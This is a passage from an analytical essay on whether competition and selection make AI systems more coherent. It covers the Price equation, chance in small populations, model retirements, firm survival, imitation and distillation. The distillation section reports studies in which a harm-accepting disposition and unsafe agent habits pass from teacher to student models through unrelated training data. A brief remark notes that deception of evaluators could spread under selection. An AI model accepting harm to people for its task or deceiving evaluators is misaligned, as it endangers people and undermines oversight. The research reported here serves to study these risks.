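The trait z is 1 for a coherent system and 0 for an incoherent one, so its average, z̄, is the share of systems that are coherent. A system's relative fitness, w, is the number of successors it leaves divided by the average number.

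*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner 2020) calls the equation's first term selection and its second transmission. The selection term is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive if coherent systems leave more successors than incoherent ones and zero if all the systems are alike. The transmission term is the average difference in the trait between systems and their successors, weighted by how many successors each system has.

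Suppose 90 percent of a population is incoherent, and an incoherent system leaves 0.95 successors for every one that a coherent system leaves. The average fitness is then 0.955, so a coherent system's relative fitness is 1 / 0.955, or about 1.047. If every successor resembles its parent, the transmission term is zero, and the coherent share rises from 10 percent to 10.47 percent in one generation.

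Changes between systems and their successors can easily outweigh selection. If retraining introduces conflicts into 4.5 percent of the coherent systems' successors, it cancels the gain from selection, and the coherent share stays at 10 percent. If retraining repairs 1 percent of the incoherent systems' successors, it adds 0.9 percentage points to the coherent share, nearly twice as much as selection does.

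The Price equation follows from definitions alone, so it can't predict anything without further assumptions about fitness and inheritance. Critics have compared it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. The average AI system becomes more coherent whether coherent systems replace the others or the others improve, and the equation's main use in the argument about AI is to separate these two changes.

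*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) shows that natural selection and the usual methods of training neural networks share a mathematical structure. In both, a push toward better performance is multiplied by a quantity that rescales it. In a population, that quantity is the variation among members, so selection has no effect on a population of identical systems, however strong the push. Training methods use other quantities, such as the curvature of the performance surface, so they can improve a single model with no rivals.

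### Eighty-six generations

If successors always resemble their parents, the simplest way to follow selection is through the odds. Incoherent systems start at 90 percent of the population, or 9 to 1. A 5 percent disadvantage multiplies those odds by 0.95 each generation, so after t generations they are 9 × 0.95ᵗ. Incoherent systems are down to 10 percent when the odds reach 1 to 9, which requires a fall by a factor of 81:

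t = ln 81 / (−ln 0.95) = 4.394 / 0.0513 ≈ 86.

The table gives the time for this and two other disadvantages. The generation lengths are illustrative: twenty-five years might be suitable for states, three months for releases of new models, and a day for prompts that a company tests overnight.

| Disadvantage per generation | Generations | At 25 years each | At three months each | At one day each |
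|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 438 | 10,950 years | 110 years | 438 days |
| 5% | 86 | 2,150 years | 21.5 years | 86 days |
| 20% | 20 | 500 years | 5 years | 20 days |

Selection is slow to eliminate rare faults. If incoherent systems have a 5 percent disadvantage, reducing their share from 10 percent to 1 percent takes another 47 generations, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 45 more.

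The last column is somewhat misleading because it assumes that a system loses the full 5 percent every day. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* avoids this problem by defining the strength of selection as a rate per unit of time. Suppose an agent loses 5 percent of its customers over three months because it contradicts itself, and customers notice the contradictions only in their quarterly accounts. If the company replaces its agents daily, the disadvantage is about 0.06 percent per generation, and the decline still takes 21.5 years. Faster copying speeds up selection only if the losses also arrive faster, or if the company has a test that detects the incoherence before customers do.

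Biologists use the same arithmetic in reverse to measure selection. *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution* applies it to two strains of a bacterium competing inside fruit fly cells. The logarithm of the ratio of one strain to the other should follow a straight line over time, and the slope gives the first strain's fitness relative to the second's. A researcher could draw the same graph for running copies of two AI agents, but couldn't tell from the slope alone whether coherence caused the difference in fitness.

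### When luck outweighs the advantage

The 86-generation figure also assumes a population large enough for luck to average out. In a small population, an incoherent lineage may win because its developer happened to sign a big customer, much as Alchian's firms could last a century by luck.

As a rule of thumb, population geneticists judge whether selection or chance will dominate by multiplying the effective population size, Nₑ, by the selective advantage or disadvantage, s. For AI systems, Nₑ is the number of lineages that vary independently, so a million copies of one model don't count as a million if the developer always changes them together. Casillas and Barbadilla (2017), in *Molecular Population Genetics*, put the borderline at Nₑs = 1, with selection dominating above it and chance below. *Incorporating genetic selection into individual‐based models of malaria and other infectious diseases*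 describes the transition as gradual, with both playing important roles when s is about the same size as 1/Nₑ.

Ten independent lineages and a 5 percent disadvantage give Nₑs = 0.5, so chance dominates. A simple model shows how much. At each step one lineage produces a copy, which takes the place of a lineage picked at random, and coherent lineages are slightly more likely to be the ones that copy. If k of the N lineages are coherent at the start, the chance that coherent lineages eventually take over is

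(1 − 0.95ᵏ) / (1 − 0.95ᴺ).

In the table, a tenth of the lineages start out coherent, so luck alone would give them a 10 percent chance.

| Independent lineages | Coherent at the start | Nₑs | Chance that coherent lineages take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 99.4% |

With only ten lineages, coherence barely improves a lineage's odds of taking over. If five of the ten were coherent at the start, coherent lineages would take over only 56 percent of the time. A much larger disadvantage for incoherent lineages would help, but even if they had half the fitness of coherent ones, a single coherent lineage among ten would have only an even chance of taking over. This is a serious problem for the selection argument wherever many products depend on a few models, because selection then has few lineages to act on.

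Chance also makes it hard to tell afterward whether selection has happened. *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* warns that a mutation's rising share of a population isn't direct evidence of selection, because neutral and even harmful mutations sometimes spread in small populations. If the most coherent of three leading models gained users for a year, that would be weak evidence that coherence had helped it.

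A blog post, *Fruit of Preterition*, applies the same threshold to conflicts inside an agent. Suppose part of an agent gains an advantage s by some habit that costs the whole agent r times as much. The habit can spread and persist if

1/N(parts) ≤ s ≤ 1/(r × N(agents)).

With 1,000 competing parts, 10 competing agents and r = 5, a habit that gives the part a 1 percent advantage meets both conditions. It puts the agent at a 5 percent disadvantage, but selection among ten agents is too weak to remove the habit. The post also suggests that such conflict is partly useful, because it supplies variation for later selection. The argument is heuristic, and it is unclear what in a neural network would count as a part that spreads at its rivals' expense. But it is a good reason not to expect selection to remove every small inconsistency.

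### Harris's tree of programs

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) that Hendrycks had drawn extreme conclusions without a formal model, although biology and economics have many suitable ones. He wanted a model to reflect that people will copy and recommend AI systems that please them, at least early on. He also wanted it to reflect that people can pay AI systems by results, as they do employees, and stop investing in any that shirk completely.

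Two mathematical models of AI evolution from 2026 partly answer his point. Neither includes contracts, but in the first, people control which systems spread. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) represents AI systems as programs on an endlessly branching tree. Each program designs its own successors, and no program appears twice. People decide how much computing power to give each program's successors, and that amount is the program's fitness, but people don't control what the successors are like.

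Harris uses a tree because redesign is very different from genetic mutation. Mutations are mostly small, random and roughly reversible, while an AI system might design a successor that shares almost nothing with it. A program's own fitness is therefore a poor guide to how well its descendants will do.

A program's *lineage exponent* measures its long-run success. Each generation of the program's descendants has an average fitness, and the exponent is the limit of the geometric mean of these averages as the number of generations grows, if that limit exists.

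Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times the size of B's. By the third generation, B's lineage leads by four to three, and it keeps doubling every generation while A's stays the same size. A developer that kept only the program with the best immediate results would keep A, even though B's lineage grows larger.

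A descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the descendant's success already counts toward the ancestor's. When all the exponents exist, any branch with a lower exponent than the original program shrinks toward zero as a share of the population, even if it does very well for a while.

Average fitness, however, need not rise. The biologist Ronald Fisher proved in 1930 that it can't fall without mutation. This follows from the Price equation: if the trait z is fitness itself, its covariance with relative fitness can't be negative, and without mutation the transmission term is zero. With self-design, the transmission term may be large and negative. In Harris's simplest example, each program designs only one successor, and each successor is worse than the last. Fitness can then fall to zero, because there is never an alternative for selection to favor.

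A design with higher fitness can also lose out if too many of its successors fail. Suppose one kind of program has a fitness of 1.5 but half of its successors fail, while another has a fitness of 1 and only a tenth of its successors fail. The first multiplies its working copies by 0.75 per generation and the second by 0.9, so the second takes over. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed it. If retraining tends to damage a very coherent model, a less coherent one that survives retraining better might outlast it.

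Harris then asks what would make fitness rise. One condition is that every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a successor as fit as itself. Long-run growth is then at least η times the highest fitness that any program can reach. If η is 20 percent, this guaranteed minimum is only a fifth of the highest fitness, and average fitness may go up and down forever.

The stronger condition, *η-locking*, requires every program to have at least probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as its parent and only ever makes more copies of itself. If fitness has an upper limit, locking guarantees that average fitness converges to the highest level the programs can reach, and that almost the whole population ends up close to that level. This happens because a good design keeps multiplying through its locked copies even if all its other successors fail,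 and those copies eventually vastly outnumber everything that multiplies more slowly.

If fitness has no upper limit, this guarantee fails. Each new fittest program may be so fit that its successors outnumber all the earlier locked copies, even though most of those successors are useless. Useless programs can then remain a large share of the population even as average fitness reaches new highs.

A developer does something like locking when it keeps a successful model running alongside its experimental successors. Saving the weights isn't enough, because a locked copy has to keep receiving computing power. The comparison is imperfect because Harris gives each program a fixed fitness, whereas how well a model suits customers can change from year to year.

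The theorem establishes where the population ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. Harris tracks proportions rather than a finite number of programs, so chance has no effect, and the programs can't combine their code or react to one another. Most importantly, fitness is what converges, so locking would spread coherence only if people gave more computing power to coherent systems. Harris shows that locking would also spread deception if programs could get more computing power by deceiving evaluators.

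### Selection, learning and search

Lo and Zhao do calculate times, in a model where systems can improve as well as replace each other. They start with the population from their hedging model, in which members choose between two actions and a lineage grows fastest when the share of its members taking each action matches that action's chance of success. Then one action's chance of success rises from 40 percent to 60 percent. One member in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already takes that action 60 percent of the time, and the rest belong to a lineage that still takes it 40 percent of the time.

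They compare three ways for the population to adapt:

- In *Darwinian* evolution, neither lineage changes its behavior, so the population adapts only as the better lineage replaces the other.
- In *Lamarckian* evolution, the outdated lineage also learns. It closes 10 percent of the remaining gap in each generation and passes on the improvement.
- In *agent-directed* evolution, the outdated lineage first tries out one or more variants of its behavior. Each closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half in this example. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as in the Lamarckian case.

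The measure of success is *growth regret*, the growth that the population loses because its average behavior doesn't suit the new conditions. The table shows the average number of generations it takes to reduce regret to a given fraction of its initial level.

| Way of adapting | To 10% | To 1% | To 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
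| Agent-directed, ten variants | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the better lineage starts out so rare. Each tenfold reduction in its initial share adds roughly 28 generations, and selection could never produce the right behavior if no member of the population had it to begin with. Learning doesn't need a well-adapted minority to start from.

The ranking has a condition. Learning beats selection in the long run only if the fraction of the gap it closes per generation, λ, satisfies

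λ > 1 − e^(−Δ),

where Δ is the better lineage's initial advantage in logarithmic growth. In the example Δ is 0.081, so λ must exceed 7.8 percent, and 10 percent is enough. A constant 5 percent disadvantage, as in the 86-generation case, would put the threshold at exactly 5 percent. For average times, as opposed to long-run rates, Lo and Zhao prove the ranking only for sufficiently strict targets.

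Below the threshold, learning slows adaptation in the long run because it makes the outdated lineage good enough to survive but slow to reach the best behavior. In this example, though, this slowdown would matter only after regret had become negligible, and even fairly slow learning would cut regret to 1 percent much sooner than selection alone.

Search always speeds up learning, but how much depends on the problem. If a single variant can close almost the whole gap, the gain grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of variants the agent tries. If each variant can close at most half the gap, as in the example, an agent that tried an unlimited number would still adapt less than twice as fast as an agent that tried one. So when variants cost money, the cheapest number to try is limited, and it is smaller for harder problems.

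The exact times aren't forecasts for AI, because Lo and Zhao chose the 10 percent learning rate and assume that every step of learning and search goes in the right direction. If the target is wrong, the lineage approaches the wrong behavior just as quickly. Behavior in the model is also defined as how often a system chooses one of two actions, so the results apply to coherence only if developers can improve coherence by similar steps.

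### Change without elimination

In the Lamarckian example, selection has almost no effect. The better lineage has an advantage at first, but the other lineage soon learns to behave almost identically. A rough calculation from Lo and Zhao's numbers suggests that the better lineage's share of the population would typically grow from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5 in 10,000 and then stop growing. Nearly every member of the improved population would descend from the lineage that was wrong at the start.

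States disappear too rarely for elimination to explain much of their behavior, but Waltz also relied on socialization, the copying of successful practice, which doesn't require any state to disappear. AI systems can also change without being eliminated, and far faster than states. If a bookkeeping agent keeps reversing its own entries, its developer might fix the fault in every copy overnight. The population of agents would become more coherent without any company losing customers or going bankrupt, so a low failure rate among AI companies doesn't show that their systems will stay incoherent.

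When developers fix faults, selection also becomes a weaker explanation for any coherence that results. A developer decides which faults matter, and it may fix the reversed entries while leaving contradictions that nobody complains about. Competition may motivate the fixes, but the outcome then depends on what the developer notices and how well its fixes work, so we can't infer it from survival alone.

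Learning makes elimination less accurate, too. In *Myopia of Selection*, Levinthal and Posen (2007) simulated organizations that search for better ways of working while competition removes those currently performing badly. Performance often fluctuates during such a search, so competition can remove an organization that would later have been among the best. This happens less often when the search method produces steady results, because current performance is then a better guide to future performance.

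Firms with worse long-run performance can make up most of the survivors because their results are steadier. Something similar could happen to AI agents that developers retrain every few weeks. If a company compares two agents just after a disruptive update to one of them, it may drop the one that would have been better by the end of the year. This kind of competition would favor agents that perform steadily from month to month, whether or not their choices fit a single ranking of outcomes.

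## How weak elimination lets inferior systems and developers persist

On November 30, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had released fourteen months earlier. Requests to the model now fail, and Anthropic tells customers to use Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead. The table lists this and some earlier retirements from *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's public schedule.

| Model | Released | Retired | Recommended replacement |
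|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | January 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 19, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 15, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 30, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |

Every replacement is another Claude model. Developers usually reuse the old model's data and methods, so a retirement like this is more like a change of government than the death of a state.

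A model's performance also seems to have little to do with when its developer retires it. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. For each current model, it publishes the earliest date it expects to retire that model, generally a year after release. A model that disappointed customers in its first month would probably still be available for a year, and an excellent one might last only a few months longer. If coherent and incoherent models are retired at the same age, retirement doesn't select for coherence.

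Edith Penrose doubted that enough new firms appear to force the weak ones out. AI models, however, do have to compete to stay available. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company can't keep every model available because its costs rise roughly in proportion to the number it keeps. A developer facing this limit could select harshly if it kept the models that worked best.

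Some retirements do end lineages. OpenAI scheduled seventeen older versions of its models to shut off on October 23, 2026. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) points out that this also ended the versions that customers had fine-tuned (trained further on their own examples). These fine-tuned models all stopped working on the same day regardless of quality, much as Poland disappeared as a state because of its location.

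### Models that users wanted back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users objected (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It retired the model from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, but business customers could keep using it until April 3 in assistants they had built on it (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

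Users' attachment therefore gave GPT-4o about six more months in ChatGPT. They valued its manner, which The Decoder describes as people-pleasing, and a model can be pleasant without being consistent. The trait also outlasted the model's removal from ChatGPT, because OpenAI used the complaints to adjust the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In October 2026 a campaign to save GPT-4o was still going. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes one supporter's proposal that OpenAI publish the weights, and notes that some versions were still available to programmers.

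OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o partly by noting that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. This figure probably understates users' attachment to the model, since only paying subscribers had regained access to it. If 5 percent of users paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the choice.

Anthropic made a similar exception for Claude Opus 3. After retiring it in January 2026, the company kept it available to paying users of its app, and to programmers on request, because many people liked its playful and philosophical character. The Decoder notes that Anthropic has not promised similar access to future models. But the company has promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as it exists, so a retired model can return, as about half of the states that died violently did.

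Protests don't always work. In November 2026 OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, and users complained that its replacement, GPT-6.2, was inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). If they are right about their own tasks, replacement can remove the model that works better for them.

### Companies that spend more than they earn

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. The adjusted loss excludes some costs, including $2.6 billion in stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

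Friedman acknowledged that a losing firm can survive while outsiders keep putting resources into it, and OpenAI has many such outsiders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that the company is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At that valuation, it could raise $10.9 billion by selling new shares worth less than 1 percent of the company.

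The loss doesn't show that OpenAI's systems are inferior. Revenue almost tripled in a year, and the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09 in one quarter, so investors may well be right to wait. But their money weakens the link between what customers pay for now and which developers survive. In the second quarter, OpenAI's revenue grew by only 18 percent and fell behind Anthropic's for the first time. It then released new models, cut prices aggressively and put more effort into agents, and revenue grew by almost half. A company funded only by its revenue would have had less time to recover and less room to cut prices.

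Anthropic came much closer to breaking even that quarter, with revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, or about 3 cents per dollar of revenue. The comparison is rough because the companies count sales through partners differently and Anthropic's loss isn't adjusted in the same way. Still, a rival with higher revenue and a far smaller loss has not driven OpenAI out of the market.

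A developer can also survive inside a larger company. The rocket company SpaceX absorbed xAI, which develops the Grok models, in February 2026. SpaceX can now fund Grok with money from its other businesses even if customers prefer another model. A government that wanted a developer of its own could similarly support one through subsidies or promises to buy its products. Either kind of support makes a developer less likely to fail if its systems fall behind.

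### Why customers stay

Customers keep using a weaker system when switching to a better one takes too much work. Anthropic advises customers to test their applications on a new model well before the old one is retired. Some of its newer models reject settings that older ones accepted, such as how random the output is, so customers may have to rewrite code. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a limited period of extra access offered to organizations whose work depends on an older model.

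Suppose a law firm pays $1,000 a month for an agent, a rival developer would charge $900 for the same work, and switching would cost $3,000 in staff time. The firm would need thirty months to recover that cost, and the rival may retire its model after little more than twelve, so the firm stays. But when the firm's current model is retired, it has to switch to another model anyway. If adopting the same developer's new model costs $2,000, choosing the rival costs only $1,000 more, which the firm recovers in ten months. Frequent retirements could therefore strengthen competition between developers, unless developers make their own new models very easy to adopt.

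### How slowly markets remove mistaken investors

Financial markets ought to be good at removing people who make bad decisions, since every mistake can cost money. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, call this the market selection hypothesis, the idea that markets shift wealth toward rational decision-makers until the others hardly matter. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, modeled investors who were wrong about how fast the economy grows. If investors differed only in their beliefs, those with wrong beliefs eventually lost out, but Yan's calibrations showed that this process was "excessively slow".

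A simple case shows how it can take centuries. Ana and Ben start with equal wealth and bet against each other once a year on a fair coin. Ana correctly believes that heads has a 50 percent chance, and Ben thinks it has a 55 percent chance. Each divides all of his or her wealth between heads and tails in proportion to those beliefs. When the coin lands heads, Ben's wealth relative to Ana's is multiplied by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1. When it lands tails, it is multiplied by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. One of each multiplies it by 0.99, so Ben typically loses about 1 percent relative to Ana every two years. Falling from half of their combined wealth to a tenth would take him

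2 × ln 9 / (−ln 0.99) ≈ 437 years.

Ben might never fall that far. Yan found that if investors' preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs are persistently wrong can come to dominate the market. Suppose Ana spends 5 percent of her wealth each year and Ben spends 4 percent. Spending less gains him about 1.05 percent a year relative to Ana, while his mistake costs him about 0.5 percent, so he eventually owns nearly everything. A developer whose investors will wait ten years for a profit might outlast a better one whose investors want their money back in three.

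This research transfers only partly to AI. Blume and Easley explain that nearly all of it assumes traders who already maximize expected utility, though their beliefs may be false. Ben's choices are already coherent, so the market selects against his error without making him more consistent. An agent with circular preferences might lose money much faster if someone traded against it. How fast a trader loses money also depends on how often it bets, and a trading program could make 437 bets in an hour.

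### Worse performers that never leave

Sometimes competition doesn't remove the worse performers however long it lasts. Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, models a market of careful and careless traders. Careful traders profit from careless traders' mistakes, and careless traders benefit because careful ones keep prices close to their proper level. Each type therefore does better when the other is common. If x is the share of careful traders, the two types grow at the rates

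careful: 1 + (1 − x) − (cost of careful trading)

careless: 1 + 0.6x − (cost of careless trading).

The market settles where the rates are equal. The first row of the table is Zhang's example, and the other rows use the same formula.

| Extra cost of careful trading | Long-run share of careful traders |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37.5% |
| 0 | 62.5% |
| −0.3 | 81% |
| −0.6 | 100% |

Careless traders disappear only when careful trading is cheaper by at least 0.6. Careless coding agents could persist in a similar way if they relied on software that careful ones had tested and repaired. In another version of the model, each type makes conditions worse for the other, and the one that starts out common enough takes over. With Zhang's numbers, careful traders win only if they begin with more than 37.5 percent of the market.

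Zhang chose these numbers for illustration and doesn't test them against data. Blume and Easley had already criticized models of this kind in 2008, suspecting that economists use this growth rule, called replicator dynamics, mainly because it is traditional in game theory. Still, the model shows that a careless type can persist without subsidies or loyal customers.

Blume and Easley also describe a result by the economists Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner that is worse for Friedman's argument. In their model, a firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends will almost certainly fail at some point, roughly because it pays its owners cash that it could have saved for bad times. Firms that follow some other rules have a chance of surviving forever, and they can attract investment. If new firms are varied enough, then after a long time practically all the surviving firms will be ones that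 didn't maximize profits. Firms that are cautious with money are then more likely to survive, and a firm can be cautious with money while running mediocre systems.

Firms can stay in business despite being much less productive than their competitors. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), the economist Chad Syverson reported that within a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity range makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom.

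### What companies discard every day

The case for strong elimination is based on the models that companies run, not on the companies themselves. A comment quoted on thezvi, an AI newsletter, describes current models as "cloned and then killed off a billion times a day".

Most shutdowns of AI copies do not select for any trait. A copy stops when its conversation ends, whether it worked well or badly, and the next conversation starts from the same weights and usually the same prompt.

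Companies can, however, select among prompts and tools cheaply. Suppose a travel agency writes 20 versions of the prompt for its booking agent, runs each on 100 old requests, and keeps the one that completes the most. At 10 cents a run, the test costs $200 and eliminates 19 versions overnight. States and companies have never been eliminated at that rate. But all 20 versions run on the same model, so they can differ only in ways that a prompt can change.

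A cheap test can also pick the wrong version. If one prompt succeeds 90 percent of the time and another 88 percent, the worse one will score higher in more than a quarter of tests that run each prompt on 100 requests. With 10,000 requests each, this would almost never happen, but comparing all 20 versions would cost $20,000.

The agency also decides what to test. If it keeps the prompt that travelers find friendliest, its agent may become friendlier every week while still booking hotels for the wrong nights. Competition would correct this only if the agency lost so much business that it changed its test, and a company can delay that change for years if its investors are patient or its customers find it hard to leave.

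## Imitation, distillation and shared foundation models

A developer that falls behind can survive by copying whatever the leader does better. Waltz's theory relied on states copying each other in this way, and AI companies can do it much faster. But copying also reduces the differences between competitors that selection depends on.

Suppose three companies' bookkeeping agents score 60, 70 and 80 on a test of coherence. The two weaker companies imitate the leader and each closes half of the gap, which makes the scores 70, 75 and 80. The average has risen from 70 to 75 without any company losing a customer, but the variance has fallen from 67 to 17. If customers favor higher-scoring agents by a fixed amount per point, the selection term in the Price equation is proportional to that variance, so selection is now about a quarter as strong. If the companies had copied the leader's charming manner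 instead, they would have converged on that trait in the same way.

### Whether imitation removes the worse strategy

Evolutionary game theory studies how the mix of strategies in a population changes as its members copy each other, experiment or reproduce. A strategy is *strictly dominated* if another strategy does better no matter what everyone else does. If customers pay only for finished work, a coding agent that undoes a quarter of its own changes follows a strictly dominated strategy, because an otherwise identical agent without that habit always earns more.

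Simple imitation gets rid of such strategies. Suppose each company occasionally looks at a rival picked at random and, if the rival earns more, adopts its method with a probability proportional to the difference. In a large population, this produces the replicator dynamics, the growth rule in Zhang's model of careful and careless traders. If x and y are the shares of companies using the worse and the better method, and πₓ and πᵧ are their profits, then

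d/dt ln(x/y) = πₓ − πᵧ.

Under strict dominance, the right-hand side is always negative by at least some fixed amount, so x shrinks toward zero even if every company survives. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (2019) shows that an imitation rule based only on which of two results was better, not on the size of the difference in profits, also eliminates dominated strategies.

This result is fragile. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011) proved in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics* that any deterministic rule of change that meets four mild requirements fails to eliminate strictly dominated strategies in some games. In their numerical analysis, dominated strategies sometimes kept a substantial share of the population even when they were much worse than the alternative.

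Under the rules they had in mind, members can take up strategies that nobody is using, which pure imitators can't do. A version of rock, paper, scissors shows why this matters. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −2, and players can also choose blunt scissors, which work like scissors but always score 0.1 less. When most players choose paper, scissors score almost 1 and blunt scissors almost 0.9, so players who will switch to anything better than what they have take up both. They abandon both when rock becomes common, but paper eventually comes back, and blunt scissors come back with it. Imitators, who only copy what they see, would see fewer and fewer blunt scissors for every ordinary pair, and the blunt ones would never recover.

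*Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) shows that imitation can also preserve a worse strategy when imitators favor strategies because they are rare or, as in fashion, because they are common. For example, if 80 percent of companies use a worse method, and each company looks at three others and adopts the method most of them use, the worse method's share rises to about 90 percent.

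AI developers copy successful rivals, follow fashions and invent new methods, so none of these theorems guarantees that incoherence will disappear. The elimination theorems also assume that incoherence is strictly dominated, meaning that it is always a disadvantage. That assumption fails if incoherence puts a system at a disadvantage in some markets but not in others.

### How one model learns from another

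*Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This lets a developer copy a rival's model more directly than before, when copying meant guessing how the rival had built it.

The developer has the teacher complete a set of questions or tasks, often with written reasoning, and usually discards the wrong answers. The student then works through each remaining response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's token more probable. The penalty at each position is −ln p, where p is the probability the student gave the teacher's token. It falls from 2.3 when p is 10 percent to 0.22 when p is 80 percent.

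A developer that can see the teacher's output probabilities can also train the student to match them. In *on-policy* distillation, the student generates its own responses and the teacher only scores them.

The standard penalty weights every token equally. In a 2,000-token record of an agent's work, the decision to keep its database design rather than start over might take ten tokens, or half a percent of the total. A student model could imitate the other 1,990 tokens very well and still make that decision badly.

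### What passes to the student

Some dispositions pass from teacher to student even when nobody intends it. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of the same model on 22 short scenarios, one to accept a risk of harm to people for the sake of its task and the other to avoid it. In a separate test of such choices, the first version avoided the harm 25 percent of the time and the second 56 percent. Their scores on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning were almost identical (74.0 and 74.5 percent).

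Both versions then answered the same science and mathematics questions, and Tang and Yen trained smaller models from other families or generations on the correct answers, which contained no harmful requests or refusals. One of these students, Qwen2.5-7B, avoided harm 31 percent of the time after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 59 percent after learning from the other.

The two teachers would have produced different tokens at only about 2 percent of positions, often in ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving those positions out of training reduced the gap between students by 29 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and by 59 percent for Granite-4.1-8B. On-policy distillation also passed on the disposition, even though the students generated all the text themselves.

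But this inheritance was weaker when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers based on a Mistral model, and the Granite students barely differed. How often students complied with harmful requests didn't consistently depend on the teacher. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) likewise found that an agent's habits in choosing actions can pass to students through records of unrelated tasks, although the effect's strength varied a lot between training runs.

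Distillation also changes some traits that no one chose to change. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that models distilled from a reasoning teacher gave toxic responses to ordinary prompts about as often as a comparison model (20 against 18 percent), but gave stereotyped responses more than twice as often (10.5 against 4.9 percent). *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) points out that a student can perform well and still assign substantially different probabilities from its teacher.

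The evidence on reasoning suggests that student models pick up a teacher's style more easily than its judgment. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared the model DeepSeek-R1 with six students trained on its written reasoning. R1 tended to write more about problems that took people longer to solve, with an average correlation of 0.64. The students' correlation was 0.34, lower than the 0.53 of comparable models that hadn't learned from R1.

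The students were still more accurate than those comparable models (90 percent against 86 percent), but they wrote about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer. Hu and colleagues infer that students multiply their usual length by the same factor on every problem. Averages for six models can't establish that for individual problems, and human solving time is an indirect measure of how much reasoning a problem needs. Still, the students seem to have learned R1's overall length better than how R1 varies its length between problems.

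### Recovering from mistakes

An agent that works for hours has to notice its mistakes and recover from them. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) tests how well distillation teaches this. The teacher and student began as the same model, but the teacher also received written guidance on how to do the tasks. The training examples varied both in which of the two had carried out the earlier steps of the task and in which began writing the current step. The table gives the percentage of tasks that one model, Qwen3-14B, completed after each kind of training.

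| Earlier steps by | Current step begun by | Questions needing tools | Office tasks | Simulated household | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | 19.8 | 7.8 | 42.3 | 9.1 |
| Teacher | Teacher | 84.9 | 75.2 | 72.1 | 75.6 |
| Student | Teacher | 85.2 | 77.5 | 74.5 | 79.4 |
| Teacher | Student | 84.3 | 74.8 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| Student | Student | 79.1 | 70.9 | 67.8 | 67.9 |

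All four kinds of training greatly improved the student's performance when it started a task from the beginning. Gao and colleagues then had the students take over tasks in which the untrained model had already made a mistake. Students that had learned entirely from the teacher's work lost their advantage, succeeding about as often as those in the bottom row. The students that recovered best had been trained on examples in which the teacher took over after the student's earlier steps.

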